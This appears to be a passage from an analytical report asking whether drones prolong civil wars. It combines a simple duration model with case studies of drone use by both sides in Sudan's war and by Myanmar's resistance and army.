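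Some armies can also replace drones with other weapons. *Under the New Logic of Drone Warfare* (Sterman, 2026) describes how Myanmar's military has turned to paramotors and other crewed light aircraft, which offer cheap firepower like drones. The resistance's National Unity Government counts more than 1,600 strikes by these aircraft since 2025, compared with 1,459 by drones. It also counts more than 7,500 air strikes. The military could therefore keep bombing without drones. The resistance has no other aircraft, so losing its drones would hurt it more.

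### Guerrilla wars and conventional wars

Drones could greatly change how long a war lasts if they push rebels from one way of fighting to another. Balcells and Kalyvas analysed 142 finished civil wars. Conventional wars, in which both sides have heavy weapons and fight along front lines, lasted 40 months on average. Irregular, or guerrilla, wars averaged 113 months, and wars between two lightly armed sides averaged 49. Irregular wars still lasted about 2.5 times as long as conventional ones when terrain, income, outside support and other factors were held constant.

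How these wars ended also differed. Governments won 66 percent of irregular wars and rebels won 11 percent. In conventional wars rebels won about 40 percent and governments 38 percent. The rest ended in draws, meaning that the government conceded some of the rebels' demands. Multiplying each share by the yearly chance that a war of that type ends gives rough ending rates:

| Type of war | Average length | Government victory | Rebel victory | Draw |
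|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 3.3 years | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Irregular | 9.4 years | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The calculation, which assumes that the rates stay constant over a war, shows that governments win most irregular wars but win them slowly. A government is less likely to win an irregular war than a conventional one in any given year (0.07 versus 0.11), but much more likely to win it eventually. A government whose drones drive rebels into hiding may therefore improve its chances of winning and still face a longer war.

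The finding on length holds up in a second dataset, but the finding on who wins is weaker there. Parsons and colleagues (2022) reproduced 10 of 14 claims by Balcells and Kalyvas, but could not reproduce the other four because some of the code was missing. A bigger problem is that only twelve of the wars changed type during the fighting. Groups that choose guerrilla warfare often have local support and difficult terrain to retreat to. A conventional force that drones have pushed into guerrilla warfare may have neither, and could collapse much sooner than the averages suggest.

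### How drones could end a war sooner

Drones shorten a war if they raise one side's yearly chance of winning by more than they lower the other side's chance and the chance of a settlement combined. In the earlier invented example, the war lasts 4 years on average. If drones double the government's yearly chance of victory from 0.10 to 0.20 and cut the rebels' from 0.05 to 0.02, the average falls to 3.1 years. The same applies when drones help rebels, as they may have done during the resistance's advances in Myanmar.

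Drones can shorten a war only if the advantage they give lasts. Calcara and colleagues point out that a foreign power can rebalance a war fought heavily with drones by sending its ally air defences, jamming equipment and trained crews. The side with drones also needs soldiers to take ground, since drones cannot hold territory. *The drone revolution?* discusses this limit too. Finally, the losing side must collapse or accept terms. If it scatters and becomes a guerrilla force, the war may go on for years.

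Ethiopia's government only partly met these requirements. In 2021 the Tigrayan forces were advancing over fairly flat country with long supply lines, and drones may have tipped the battle against them. But the government stopped its counter-offensive at the border of Tigray that December. Kurtz and colleagues explain that the same tactics would not have worked against guerrillas in Tigray's mountains. Drones may have made the 2022 ceasefire possible by keeping the Tigrayans from winning, but without drones the war might have ended sooner, in a Tigrayan victory.

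The government has since used drones against an insurgency in the Amhara region, where more than 70 strikes have killed at least 669 people since 2023. There, too, drones have let it hit fighters who gather in the open, but Kurtz and colleagues stress that this is far from securing victory. Brendon Cannon, who has studied drone use in sub-Saharan wars, also says they offer tactical advantages but rarely bring victory, according to allAfrica's *Africa's Drone Wars Are Growing*.

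### If both sides' drones cancel out

Suppose that both sides have drones and neither gains an advantage. It might seem that the war should then last as long as it would have without them. But the balance of power depends on the ratio between the two sides' chances of victory, while the length of the war depends on the sum of all the ways it can end. Drones can change the sum without changing the ratio. In the invented example, the government is always twice as likely to win as the rebels:

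| Effect of drones on both sides | Government victory | Rebel victory | Settlement | Expected length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No net effect | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 4 years |
| Attacks succeed half as often | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 5.7 years |
| Attacks succeed twice as often | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.5 years |

Drones can prolong a war without shifting the balance of power, so the sceptics who say that drones rarely shift it and the writers who say that drones prolong wars can both be right. The view that drones shorten wars conflicts more directly with the view that they prolong them, since drones cannot both raise and lower the total chance that a given war ends.

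Which row is closest to reality depends on whether drones help attackers or defenders more. Calcara, Zaccagnini and colleagues (2023), in *Military drones, air defence, and the hider-finder competition in air warfare*, argue that medium-altitude long-endurance (MALE) drones do not favour attackers, because air defences can shoot them down. Kurtz and colleagues find that drones can stop large columns from advancing on a city but cannot stop armed groups from controlling the people they live among. Both findings are evidence against the idea that drones revolutionise war, but they are consistent with drones making wars harder to win.

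A higher chance of settlement could offset the lower chance of victory. In the second row, the combined chance of victory falls by 0.075 a year, so the chance of a settlement would have to rise from 0.10 to 0.175 to keep the average at 4 years. Balcells and Kalyvas suggest it might rise when two sides are evenly matched, because each learns from the fighting what the other can do. This may bring on the painful stalemate that Zartman saw as a reason to settle. In their data, half of the wars between two lightly armed sides ended in draws. But those wars were fought without cheap drones, and nobody has shown that a stalemate enforced by drones has the same effect.

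Drones could also lengthen wars by drawing in foreign states. Lawfare argues that drones make intervention cheaper and politically safer, because the intervening state risks fewer of its own people. In one of Balcells and Kalyvas's models, wars lasted about 2.2 times as long when rebels had substantial outside support and 1.7 times as long when governments did, though the second result is statistically weak. *On the Duration of Civil War* finds that military intervention on the rebels' side shortens wars, but it measures something different, since Balcells and Kalyvas count money and ideological backing as well as military help. If cheap drones bring in more backers on both sides, they could lengthen a war without giving either army an advantage at the front.

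## Sudan: did drones keep the Rapid Support Forces in the war?

The RSF used few drones in the first two years of Sudan's war and has used many since, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. If drones kept it in the war, they should have helped it survive a setback that would otherwise have defeated it. Its worst setback came in March 2025, when the army drove it out of Khartoum.

The comparison is rough because the army's drones also improved over these years, and the RSF acquired howitzers, air defences and foreign crews as well as long-range drones. The drones' effect is easier to judge by looking at whether they changed who held ground at each stage.

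### Khartoum, April 2023 to March 2025

Both sides began with small drones. Zaidan writes that the RSF flew short-range models in Khartoum in the first month of the war, and that the army then armed civilian drones with help from Ukraine. Human Rights Watch's *Fanning Flames* (2024) identified civilian DJI drones held by both sides, along with equipment for jamming drones. The RSF also had an attack drone that carried 120-millimetre munitions.

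The army soon carried out far more drone strikes than the RSF. ACLED's *Drone warfare reaches deeper into Sudan as peace talks stall* (2024) counts over 280 by the army between April 2023 and mid-August 2024, or about 18 a month, and at least 10 by the RSF. The true gap may differ because these counts leave out drones used in ground fighting and may miss strikes that the army intercepted. About 98 percent of the army's strikes hit Khartoum state, where its troops were trying to retake the capital.

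After 16 months of war the army had not retaken Khartoum, despite having jets as well as drones. It did so seven months later. UN investigators date the growth of its foreign-supplied drone fleet to late 2023, more than a year earlier. Zaidan considers the army's converted civilian drones very effective in city fighting. Drones probably helped the army to recapture Khartoum, but none of these accounts separates their effect from that of infantry, artillery and jets.

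During the same period, the RSF held on in the capital for nearly two years against an army that controlled the air, with hardly any long-range strikes of its own. This is more direct evidence of whether it needed drones.

From May 2024 the RSF also sent drones against bases and airports far behind the front, in states such as Gedaref and White Nile. ACLED thought the RSF wanted to wear down the army's troops and stretch their defences. On 31 July two strikes hit a military ceremony in Red Sea state that General Burhan was attending, reportedly killing five servicemen. The day before, Burhan's government had conditionally accepted an American invitation to ceasefire talks, but it later turned the invitation down. The army said it stayed away because the RSF was still in residential areas, which the army believed a May 2023 agreement required the RSF to leave, rather than because of the drone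 strikes.

### Port Sudan, May 2025

The attacks on Port Sudan lasted from 3 to 9 May 2025. The city is about 1,600 kilometres from Nyala, the RSF's air base in Darfur, according to *Long-range 'kamikaze' drones near RSF base could worsen Sudan conflict*, a Reuters report published by TimesLIVE. That distance rules out some of the drones that analysts have suggested were used.

The RSF had Chinese CH-95 drones at Nyala that spring. Reuters reports that they can strike targets up to 200 kilometres away, an eighth of the distance from Nyala to Port Sudan. Zaidan puts their range at 250 kilometres and says they can reach Port Sudan, but they could do so only from a launch site far closer than Nyala.

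A better candidate is a one-way attack drone with a delta-shaped wing and a typical range of about 2,000 kilometres. Satellite images that Yale researchers shared with Reuters show 13 such drones and launch equipment near Nyala airport on 6 May, in the middle of the attacks. The drones were gone by 9 May, the day the attacks ended. The researchers thought they were one of two Chinese models. Two other experts agreed on the likely range but could not confirm who made the drones.

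At the time, some analysts suspected that the drones were launched from east of Sudan, because they knew of no RSF drone that could fly so far. Sudan's government accused the United Arab Emirates of attacking from a Red Sea base with warplanes and one-way drones, but the UAE denied it. The satellite images remove the main reason to doubt that the RSF could have carried out the attack, but they don't prove that the drones at Nyala hit Port Sudan. Zaidan also cites the Centre for Information Resilience, an open-source investigations group, which found that wreckage from Port Sudan resembled debris reportedly left by an earlier RSF attack in North Darfur. The resemblance suggests that the RSF was responsible, but it doesn't show where the drones were launched.

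The attacks did not move the front line. If they helped the RSF hold ground, it was by forcing the army to protect a distant city with air defences it could have used nearer the fighting.

### El Fasher, October 2025

El Fasher is where drones are most likely to have changed who held territory. It was the last big city in Darfur outside RSF control. The RSF captured it on 26 and 27 October 2025 after an 18-month siege, according to a UN fact-finding mission's report to the Human Rights Council (2026).

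Yale's Nathaniel Raymond says that the RSF could not have taken the city without its drones. In Arab News' *Drones are making Sudan’s war even deadlier for civilians* (2026), he describes drones that cut off trapped civilians' communications and struck where they detected a signal. Mohamed Chande Othman, who chairs the UN mission, said in a speech in UNOG Newsroom's *HRC63* (2026) that former Colombian soldiers operated and maintained RSF drones and trained personnel, including before and during the takeover.

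But the RSF had already used drones against El Fasher and failed to take the city. In the summer of 2024 it typically shelled the city and struck it with drones for several days, then sent in ground troops from several directions. ACLED describes major assaults on 3 and 10 August. In the second, RSF fighters got into a neighbourhood near the airport before the Joint Forces, an alliance of Darfur armed groups, drove them back with reportedly heavy losses.

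By October 2025, many things besides the drones had changed. El Fasher had been under siege for another year, and parts of the region's population had already been in famine in August 2024. The RSF had foreign specialists, and its retreat from Khartoum may have freed fighters for Darfur. Drones may have been necessary to take the city, as Raymond believes, but the RSF's failed assaults show that the drones it had in 2024 were not enough.

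If Raymond is right, drones helped an attacker take a city rather than a defender hold one. The effect on the length of the war is less clear. Taking El Fasher brought the RSF closer to controlling all of Darfur, but not much closer to ruling Sudan. The army also lost a garrison that it could have tried to reach in a later offensive into Darfur. The city's capture probably lowered the chance of a government victory more than it raised the chance of an RSF victory.

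### Kordofan and the drone campaigns of 2026

The main front in 2026 was in Kordofan, the region between Darfur and Khartoum. The RSF massed troops around El Obeid, the capital of North Kordofan, and bombarded it with drones for months. Observers expected a ground assault, but ACLED reported in July that fighting had broken out along the Chadian border instead. The RSF attacked villages there and seized Um Baru, while the Joint Forces, with army support, captured villages elsewhere in North and West Darfur. The RSF then diverted troops meant for El Obeid to the west.

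Meanwhile, drone attacks on El Obeid had nearly stopped. ACLED attributes this to stronger air defences. The army had added jamming and begun using its own drones to intercept the RSF's. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Sudan's RSF steps up deadly drone attacks on frontline cities* (2026), instead reported that the RSF appeared to have scaled back its strikes for several weeks under international pressure. ACLED's explanation fits July better, because the RSF redirected its drone campaign to less protected places such as al-Dabbah, in Northern State.

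The lull ended in August, when RSF drones struck targets in River Nile, Khartoum and North Kordofan states, according to allAfrica. The capital had been calm for months, AFP reported in *Paramilitary force launches drone attacks across Sudan*, published in The Standard. On 8 September a drone hit a crowded courtroom in Um Ruwaba, in North Kordofan, and killed about 10 people. Another struck a college in El Obeid the next day. In October, after the Joint Forces took Bir Saliba in West Darfur, a strike attributed to the RSF killed several people there, including six women, allAfrica reported. Most of the victims were displaced people who had come to work in the fields. On 22 November drones killed five children in Khartoum and its twin city Omdurman, Amgad (2026) reported in *Drone attacks kill five children, injures 10 in Khartoum and Omdurman*.

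None of these strikes is known to have gained the RSF any territory. The army still held El Obeid and Um Ruwaba in late September, after months of bombardment.

Low interception rates help explain how the strikes could continue for so long. The Arab Center's overall rates are about 13 percent for the army and 2.3 percent for the RSF. The army did better at El Obeid, which was unusually well defended. In the first three weeks of July, it intercepted three drones there while two RSF strikes got through, an interception rate of 60 percent from a very small sample. If the RSF met too much resistance at El Obeid, it could attack easier targets.

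Despite their low rate, the RSF's air defences could still hurt the army, because many of the drones they face are large, expensive aircraft that the army hopes to use again. Zaidan reports that defence analysts at Janes had verified three crashes of Turkish-made Akinci drones by September 2025. The analysts also identified a missile part in RSF footage that closely resembled a component of the FK-2000, a Chinese air defence system. Some of the crashes may not have been shootdowns, but the army took the FK-2000 seriously enough to destroy one with an Akinci in South Kordofan in February 2026.

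### Were the drone raids a sign of weakness?

In August 2026, Al-Monitor's *RSF turns to drones, new fronts as Sudan battlefield pressure grows* suggested that the new wave of RSF drone attacks showed the group was fighting back, but also pointed to limited supply lines and difficulty mounting ground offensives beyond its strongholds. On this reading, the RSF was using drones against cities because it could no longer capture them.

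The timing of the drone campaigns supports this. Reuters found that the RSF relied more on drones after it lost territory in central and eastern Sudan in early 2025. At El Obeid, months of drone strikes did not lead to the expected ground assault, and the RSF had to send troops from that front to defend positions in Darfur.

However, the RSF was already making raids deep behind the front in mid-2024, when it still held parts of Khartoum and was attacking El Fasher. A force on the offensive can also use drones to draw defenders away from the front. The RSF still won some ground in the summer of 2026: it took Um Baru, and Al-Monitor reported that it had seized a border town in August. The raids are better evidence that the RSF could not advance in central Sudan than that it was close to collapse.

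A force that cannot take cities can still keep a war going. If the RSF was too weak to attack in Kordofan and the army was too weak to invade Darfur, neither side was likely to win, which is the stalemate ACLED described in July.

### What the UN Fact-Finding Mission found

In September 2026 the UN's Fact-Finding Mission for the Sudan reported in *Fuelling Sudan's conflict* that it had reasonable grounds to believe both sides had committed serious violations of human rights and humanitarian law, which may amount to war crimes. According to the mission's press release, reposted in The Africanists' *UN report on Sudan*, foreign suppliers had substantially improved both sides' drones and let them strike far beyond the front lines.

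The deadliest RSF attack in the press release took place on 4 December 2025 in Kalogi, South Kordofan. According to Sudan Tribune's *Foreign support, deadly drone strikes in Sudan war* (2026), drones hit a kindergarten, then rescuers and a rural hospital. The strikes killed 114 people, about 60 of them children.

The deadliest army strike in the release hit the teaching hospital in Ed Daein, East Darfur, on 20 March 2026. It struck the emergency ward and the blood bank, killing at least 70 people and wounding 146. Othman told the Human Rights Council that it left more than two million people without critical health services. The army denied responsibility, but two military officials told reporters that the intended target was a nearby police station, according to Arab News. The mission also attributed to the army a drone attack on the market in Yabus, Blue Nile state, that killed at least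 13 civilians.

JURIST's *UN Fact-Finding Mission warns foreign support is fueling Sudan’s war* (2026) reports the mission's finding that, in Kalogi, El Obeid and elsewhere, the RSF broke the rules requiring attackers to verify that a target is military and take precautions to limit harm to civilians. The mission also found that the strike on the Ed Daein hospital breached the protection that Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol II give to sick and wounded people in civil wars.

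The mission's press release says the RSF's drone strikes in El Obeid were especially frequent between July and August 2026, but ACLED recorded very few there in the first three weeks of July. The Darfur Network for Human Rights' summary of the mission's report, carried by allAfrica, dates the attacks to between May and July, which fits ACLED's count better.

The mission identified two of the army's foreign drones. Wreckage from strikes in Darfur and Kordofan contained components consistent with the Turkish-made Akinci, a large armed drone. The other was the Yiha III, a loitering munition that the army used in Blue Nile and West Kordofan. Sudan Tribune describes the Yiha III as Chinese, but the Darfur Network says only that it is foreign-supplied, so its country of origin is uncertain.

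The report covers the RSF's outside support in much more detail than the army's. It estimates that between 350 and 2,000 Colombian contractors worked for the RSF, and it traces a supply network linked to people and companies in the UAE, whose government denies arming either side. But Othman said the investigation into the army's foreign support was only at an initial stage, so the difference in detail is not evidence that the army received less help.

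*UN report finds Sudanese Armed Forces used foreign-supplied drones in attacks* (2026), published in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, argues that the report is harsher on the army than on the RSF. In the mission's own press release, however, the findings on recruitment and supply networks concern the RSF, and those on unlawful strikes concern both sides.

### The toll

These are the available figures for deaths from drones:

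| Period | Counted by | Whose deaths | Deaths from drones | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | ACLED | Fighters and civilians | At least 2,670 | Arab News |
| January to April 2026 | UN | Civilians | At least 880 | Arab News |
| January to 11 May 2026 | UN | Civilians | Over 1,000 | Sudan Tribune |
| January to June 2026 | UN | Civilians | Over 1,100 | Zaidan |
| January to October 2026 | UN | Civilians | Over 1,630 | UN press release |

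The UN's figures are running totals, so adding them together would count the same deaths several times. They are also too rounded to show changes from month to month. The figure for 11 May is over 1,000, as is the total for all of January to May in Radio Dabanga's *UN Human Rights Council* (2026).

ACLED's figures show that the average drone attack killed almost four times as many people in 2025 as in the year before. Attacks rose by 81 percent, while deaths from them rose by 600 percent. Larger weapons and more crowded targets could both explain the increase in deaths per attack.

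The UN's figures also suggest that drones have partly replaced other ways of killing. Its human rights office counted at least 3,384 civilian deaths from all causes in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, drones killed over 1,100 civilians, about 80 percent of the recorded total, which implies about 1,400 deaths in all. Recorded deaths fell by more than half while drones became the main cause. Some of the fall may reflect deaths that investigators had not yet confirmed, and massacres on the ground can make one half-year much worse than another. Still, the figures are stronger evidence that drones have changed how people die in this war than that they have made it deadlier.

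### Would the RSF have lost without drones?

The RSF was a strong ground force long before it had long-range drones. *Major state and non-state armed groups*, from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), puts it at 70,000 to 100,000 fighters around the start of the war. They were light infantry who relied mainly on vehicles with heavy guns and also had anti-tank missiles and portable anti-aircraft weapons. In March 2026, allAfrica reported that the group had conquered vast areas of western and southern Sudan, relying on supply routes through neighbouring countries.

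The RSF also had its own income. ENACT (2025), a research programme on organised crime in Africa, lists gold mining, black-market fuel, looted goods and illegal taxes among the RSF's sources of money, and judges these to be beyond its adversaries' reach. In March 2024, a year before the RSF lost Khartoum, several hundred kilograms of gold, supposedly from an RSF mine, passed through South Sudan on the way to the UAE, according to *The illicit transnational supply chains sustaining Sudan's conflict* (Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime).

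The defeat in Khartoum was still serious. A Washington Post reporter saw piles of weapons there that the army said the RSF had abandoned, according to Reader Supported News' *Surface-to-Air Missiles and Deadly Drones Spread on Sudan’s Battlefields*. But the army had needed almost two years to retake the capital, and to finish the war it would have had to fight its way across Kordofan into Darfur, where the RSF had its strongholds and access to foreign supplies.

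The army's best chance against the RSF lay in its own drones. Kurtz and colleagues found MALE drones most useful against forces that, like the RSF, travel in gun trucks across open country. But the RSF acquired air defences that could threaten large drones, and these may have done as much as its own drones to protect its hold on the west. Like its drones, the air defences came from abroad, so foreign support could have been essential to the RSF's survival even if drones were not.

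On this evidence, the RSF would probably have survived the loss of Khartoum even without drones, at least in Darfur, but as a weaker force. It might still have been besieging El Fasher, and the army could have moved air defences from distant cities to the front. Drones therefore probably made a government victory less likely, but the evidence does not show that they prevented one.

An effect of that size would be hard to detect in the length of one war. In the invented example above, the government has a 0.10 chance of winning each year and the war lasts 4 years on average. If drones cut that chance to 0.07 and changed nothing else, the average would rise to about 4.5 years.

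The main obstacle to a settlement is political, so the RSF's drones mattered less than they would have if they had also made one less likely. Burhan insists on fighting until the RSF surrenders or is beaten. The RSF has been more open to talks, The National reports, but rejects any process that recognises Burhan's government as legitimate. Gabriella Tejeda of the Soufan Center, a security research group, told Arab News that foreign backers' continued investment in the war shows that neither side wants a resolution. That investment includes drones, artillery and trained fighters.

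Some governments blame this wider support for the length of the war. In September, a British-led group of states told the Human Rights Council that illegal weapons and outside support sustain the conflict (UK government, *UN Human Rights Council 63 joint statement for the interactive dialogue*, 2026). Sudan's government says that foreign backing for the RSF is prolonging the war (Radio Dabanga, *UN Human Rights Council urged to widen Sudan arms embargo*). The Sudanese army also has foreign drones.

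If neither side had had drones, the army might have recaptured Khartoum later or not at all, because it concentrated its early drone strikes there. The RSF might have kept part of the capital but failed to take El Fasher. Drones helped each side at different times, and the evidence does not show whether the war would have been shorter without them.

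## Myanmar: did drones help the rebels, the army or neither?

Myanmar's resistance had a large drone force before the army did, and then lost its lead. After early 2024 the army jammed more of the resistance's drones, China restricted supplies, and resistance drone strikes fell sharply. Myanmar's civil war is the best test of what happens to rebels when drones become harder to get and use.

### A drone force built from commercial machines

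The military's crackdown on protests in 2021 drove many young people out of the cities to join rural fighters and the older ethnic armies. The new groups, called People's Defence Forces (PDFs), had few guns and little ammunition. *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold, 2026) describes how they first attacked convoys with home-made bombs, then added drones within months. Many people already knew how to fly Chinese farm drones, and anyone could order a camera drone online. The Diplomat (2025) describes parts bought on shopping sites in border regions or smuggled in from China and Thailand. ACLED dates the first reported resistance drone strike to December 2021, in the central region of Sagaing.

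A month later, Richard Horsey of the International Crisis Group said such devices would not win the war. But videos of the attacks went viral on Facebook, and he noted in Bellingcat's *Myanmar's Rebels Get Resourceful With Improvised Drones* (2022) that the videos could raise morale and bring in donations for more drones. He later rated the drones more highly, writing in War on the Rocks that they gave the resistance an edge against fortified bases and supply lines.

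The ethnic armies and the new groups trained each other. Some ethnic armies sheltered the new groups and taught them to fight, as AFP reported in The Standard's *Era of drones gets the drop on Myanmar*, while the city recruits brought technical skills. One recruit, an IT engineer who uses the alias 3D, leads a drone unit of about 60 people in Karenni State, on the Thai border. Geopolitical Monitor's *An Inside View into Drone Warfare in Myanmar* describes how recruits like 3D, who had never held a gun, looked like a liability to the older fighters until they started making drones using online tutorials. Zachary Abuza, who studies the region's insurgencies at the National War College in Washington, thinks the ethnic armies may already have been experimenting with drones.

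Su Mon Thant, who wrote ACLED's study, said in DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025) that the new groups' skill with drones also won them the cooperation of the larger ethnic armies. Those alliances led to many of the army's later defeats, so the drones' effect may have gone beyond the damage they did.

The Myanmar study in UNIDIR's *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Bata and Figueiredo, 2026) finds that armed groups there use drones at one of the highest rates in the world. It attributes the rapid spread to commercial components, freely available knowledge, decentralised networks for sharing it, and improvised production. Unlike the RSF in Sudan, which got its large drones from foreign suppliers, Myanmar's resistance had no comparable sponsor, so no single backer could cut off its drones. It did, however, depend on ordinary trade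 with China.

### Operation 1027

The resistance's biggest offensive, Operation 1027, was named after its start date, 27 October 2023. Three ethnic armies launched it together: the Arakan Army, the Ta'ang National Liberation Army (TNLA) and the Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army. The military had fortified thousands of positions in towns and on hilltops over decades of counterinsurgency, and the rebels had no jets and little artillery to drive it out.

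Drones let the rebels bomb the army's positions. DW puts the number of bombs dropped at about 20,000. Min Aung Hlaing, then the head of the junta, said it was over 25,000 and that the army had to abandon some posts, according to Reuters. He had some reason to exaggerate the rebels' weapons because he had just lost a lot of territory, but soldiers also described heavy bombing, including one who retreated and told the BBC that bombs fell "one batch after another like rain."

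The alliance took northern Shan State, including its border with China. Other groups then attacked too, and in the first eight months of 2024 the resistance captured nearly a hundred towns. Late that year, the BBC estimated that the military had stable control of only 21 percent of the country.

The clearest case of drones helping the rebels take ground is the capture of Shadaw, a town in Kayah (Karenni) State. ACLED reports that drones allowed resistance fighters to take it without a firefight or any casualties. Elsewhere, the effect of drones is harder to separate from that of other changes. The three armies were among the best armed in the country, and ceasefires had kept them largely out of the war since the coup. The military they attacked had already lost many soldiers and was fighting on several fronts.

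The PDFs had drones for nearly two years before Operation 1027 and used them to harass outposts, but many PDFs could not take heavily fortified towns. They lacked ammunition, heavy weapons and a command that could bring small units together. The ethnic armies had fought for decades without drones and had never made gains on the scale of Operation 1027. From this rough comparison, those gains seem to have required experienced infantry, drones and an enemy that was already overstretched. This fits the finding of Calcara and colleagues that drones work best as part of a capable army.

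### How the army overtook the resistance

ACLED's July 2025 study combines its event data with 17 interviews that Su Mon Thant conducted between March and May of that year with resistance members, soldiers who had joined the civil disobedience movement, journalists and independent analysts. The study counts over 2,100 drone strike events by the resistance, in more than 600 places, and over 570 by the military, in at least 340 places.

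These totals hide a reversal, which the monthly figures that ACLED gave DW make clear:

| Month | Resistance drone strike events | Military drone strike events |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Over 130 | Five or six |
| February 2025 | Under 40 | Nearly 50 |

The military closed the gap quickly from late 2024, and in February 2025 it carried out more strikes than the resistance for the first time. Between the two months, the resistance's count fell by about 90 and the military's rose by about 44, so about two-thirds of the change in the gap came from the resistance carrying out fewer strikes.

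The resistance captured most of those hundred towns while its strike count was already dropping, so the fall does not mean that it was losing the war throughout those 13 months. January 2024 came soon after the start of a huge offensive, so it was probably a busier month than usual. ACLED's count also leaves out drones used during ground battles, and its study finds that the army's improvements hurt the resistance most in isolated strikes away from them, so the drop in drone use at the front may have been smaller.

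### What made the resistance fly less?

ACLED attributes the decline to jamming and disrupted supplies, "among other factors". The timing helps to separate them.

The army's first response to the drones was jamming. In Radio Free Asia's *2 years after coup, drones turning the tide for Myanmar’s armed resistance*, the head of a think tank of former officers said the army was already using jammers and anti-drone guns, but an air force captain who had defected doubted that the troops could use them well. By 2025 the army had upgraded its jammers, installed them at almost all its major bases and sent portable ones into the field.

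The interviews show how jamming reduced the number of strikes. Groups lost drones, then flew the rest only when it seemed safe. One small group in Sagaing said it had gone back to fighting on the ground after jammers brought down seven of its drones. Richer groups such as the Kachin Independence Army (KIA) could cope better. Asked to compare the two sides' drones, a source using the name Tactical Raptor told DMG, a news outlet covering Rakhine State, that the army's main advantage was its greater use of jammers and electronic warfare rather than the type of drone.

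Jamming also endangers people on the ground. In November 2023 a jammed resistance drone carrying a bomb crashed into a monastery in Muse, a town on the Chinese border, destroying the building and injuring a novice monk.

China's restrictions came too late to have started the decline. The junta asked Beijing in September 2024 to block exports of drone parts and other dual-use items to the resistance, and China tightened its controls late that year. By then resistance strikes had been falling for months. The controls may explain why the number stayed low. 3D told DW that the controls made it "really, really hard" to buy or build more drones. Abuza thinks China slowed the supply but did not stop it, because buyers could switch to loose parts, search southern China's electronics malls or look in other countries.

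Over the same period, ACLED found, the cost of most drones doubled. One expert put the price of a farm drone at $3,000 in 2023 and about $6,250 by 2025. At those prices, a group with the same budget could have bought only about half as many farm drones by 2025. Resistance strikes fell by more than two-thirds, so higher prices cannot easily explain the whole decline, even if every group had felt their full effect by February 2025.

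ACLED attributes the price increase partly to the falling value of Myanmar's currency, the kyat, but this should have affected the price in dollars less than the price in kyat. If a drone costs $3,000 abroad and the kyat loses half its value, the price in kyat doubles while the price in dollars stays the same. The increase in dollars therefore points to scarcity and to the costlier smuggling routes that followed China's border closures, unless the expert converted at an outdated official rate. The weaker kyat would still have hurt groups that raised their money inside Myanmar much more than those with donors abroad.

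The best-supported explanation is that jamming helped start the decline and the supply restrictions then made lost drones harder to replace. Each problem makes the other worse, since a group that loses seven drones to jammers has to replace them at the higher price. No published data show how many drones the groups bought or lost each month, so it is impossible to say how much each cause contributed.

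Supply limits affected the army far less. Su Mon Thant told DW that the military could order a thousand drones from China at once, while resistance groups were trying to get two in three months. China also supplied the military with jamming technology, according to the Stimson Center's *Too Little, Too Late*. European sanctions did not keep components out either. Conflict Armament Research's *European components used to harden Myanmar weaponised drones* (2025) found that the army was using European anti-jamming modules to protect its drones. A company on the Chinese border had signed a promise that the modules would not go to military use, then diverted them within weeks of receiving them.

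### What the army did with its drones

The army's drones have mostly helped it stop attacks. The KIA and its allies attacked the northern town of Bhamo in December 2024 and quickly captured several sites, including the airport, but then stalled. ACLED attributes this to army drones with thermal and night-vision cameras, which made it much harder to advance. In northern Shan State, drone attacks also helped the army retake villages it had lost to the TNLA.

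The army also changed how it attacked. A resistance battalion commander said in GPS Daily's *Myanmar military adopts anti junta fighters drone tactics* that the army used to send soldiers first, but "Now they send drones first and then soldiers follow." The commander's unit had jammers, but the army's drones flew too high for them to reach.

ACLED counts at least 191 people killed in the army's drone strikes, 158 of them civilians. The true share of civilians is probably lower, because resistance fighters told Su Mon Thant that army drones had killed many more of their comrades than local media reported.

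But drones were only part of the army's recovery. It introduced conscription in February 2024, and it greatly increased its bombing from crewed aircraft.

### Do crewed aircraft matter more?

ACLED counted 197 air strikes by the military between January and May 2023, 640 in the same months of 2024 and 1,134 in the same months of 2025. The 2025 total averages about 227 a month, more than four times the number of army drone strike events in February 2025. The National Unity Government's figures, which Sterman cites, also show far fewer drone strikes than air strikes. If its three categories do not overlap, drones account for about one in seven of the strikes it has counted since 2025, slightly fewer than paramotors and other light aircraft.

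Crewed aircraft also seem to kill more people per strike:

| Weapon | Strikes counted | Deaths | Deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army drones, up to mid-2025 | Over 570 | At least 191 | About 0.3 |
| Paramotors, December 2024 to mid-2025 | Over 120 | At least 70 | About 0.6 |
| Air strikes, nine days in late 2026 | 46 | 89 civilians | About 1.9 |

The first two rows come from ACLED and the third from a November 2026 report by Radio Free Asia's Burmese service. They are not strictly comparable, and the nine days include one attack on the town of Mrauk-U that killed 31 people. The difference is still large, as expected, since a jet can carry far more explosives than a small drone.

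Paramotors, powered paragliders that carry up to three soldiers, have a narrower use. They work best in calm air over the flat central plains, and the army usually flies them where the resistance lacks the guns to shoot them down. An analyst quoted in The Week's *Myanmar military using paramotors and gyrocopters for aerial attacks on civilians* (2026) said they show that the military "can still dominate the battlespace across central Myanmar".

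Counting drone strikes understates how much drones help the army, because many drones only find resistance fighters and guide artillery and jets to them. Analysts told DW that infrared cameras on drones had made drone, artillery and air strikes more precise. Without drones, the army could have flown as many bombing raids but would have hit fewer targets.

The siege of Falam, in Chin State, shows the limits of air power without drones on either side. In 2024 and 2025 the last soldiers in the town held out in one base while jets constantly bombed the resistance and jammers blocked its drones. This delayed the soldiers' defeat, but the resistance took the base with small arms.

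Myanmar's crewed aircraft also depend on imports, in their case of jet fuel. Amnesty International reported in January 2026 that fuel was still arriving despite sanctions, on ships that turn off their tracking systems. An effective ban on aviation fuel would probably reduce the military's bombing more than a ban on drone parts, which would hurt the resistance more than the military.

### The drone war in late 2026

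By September 2026 the military was on the offensive, AFP reported in The Straits Times' *Myanmar airport shut after rebel drone attack* (2026). Analysts cited in the article called its air force vital in holding off the rebels. On 10 September the resistance attacked an air force base with six FPV drones. The base shares a site with Mandalay's international airport, which closed for two days.

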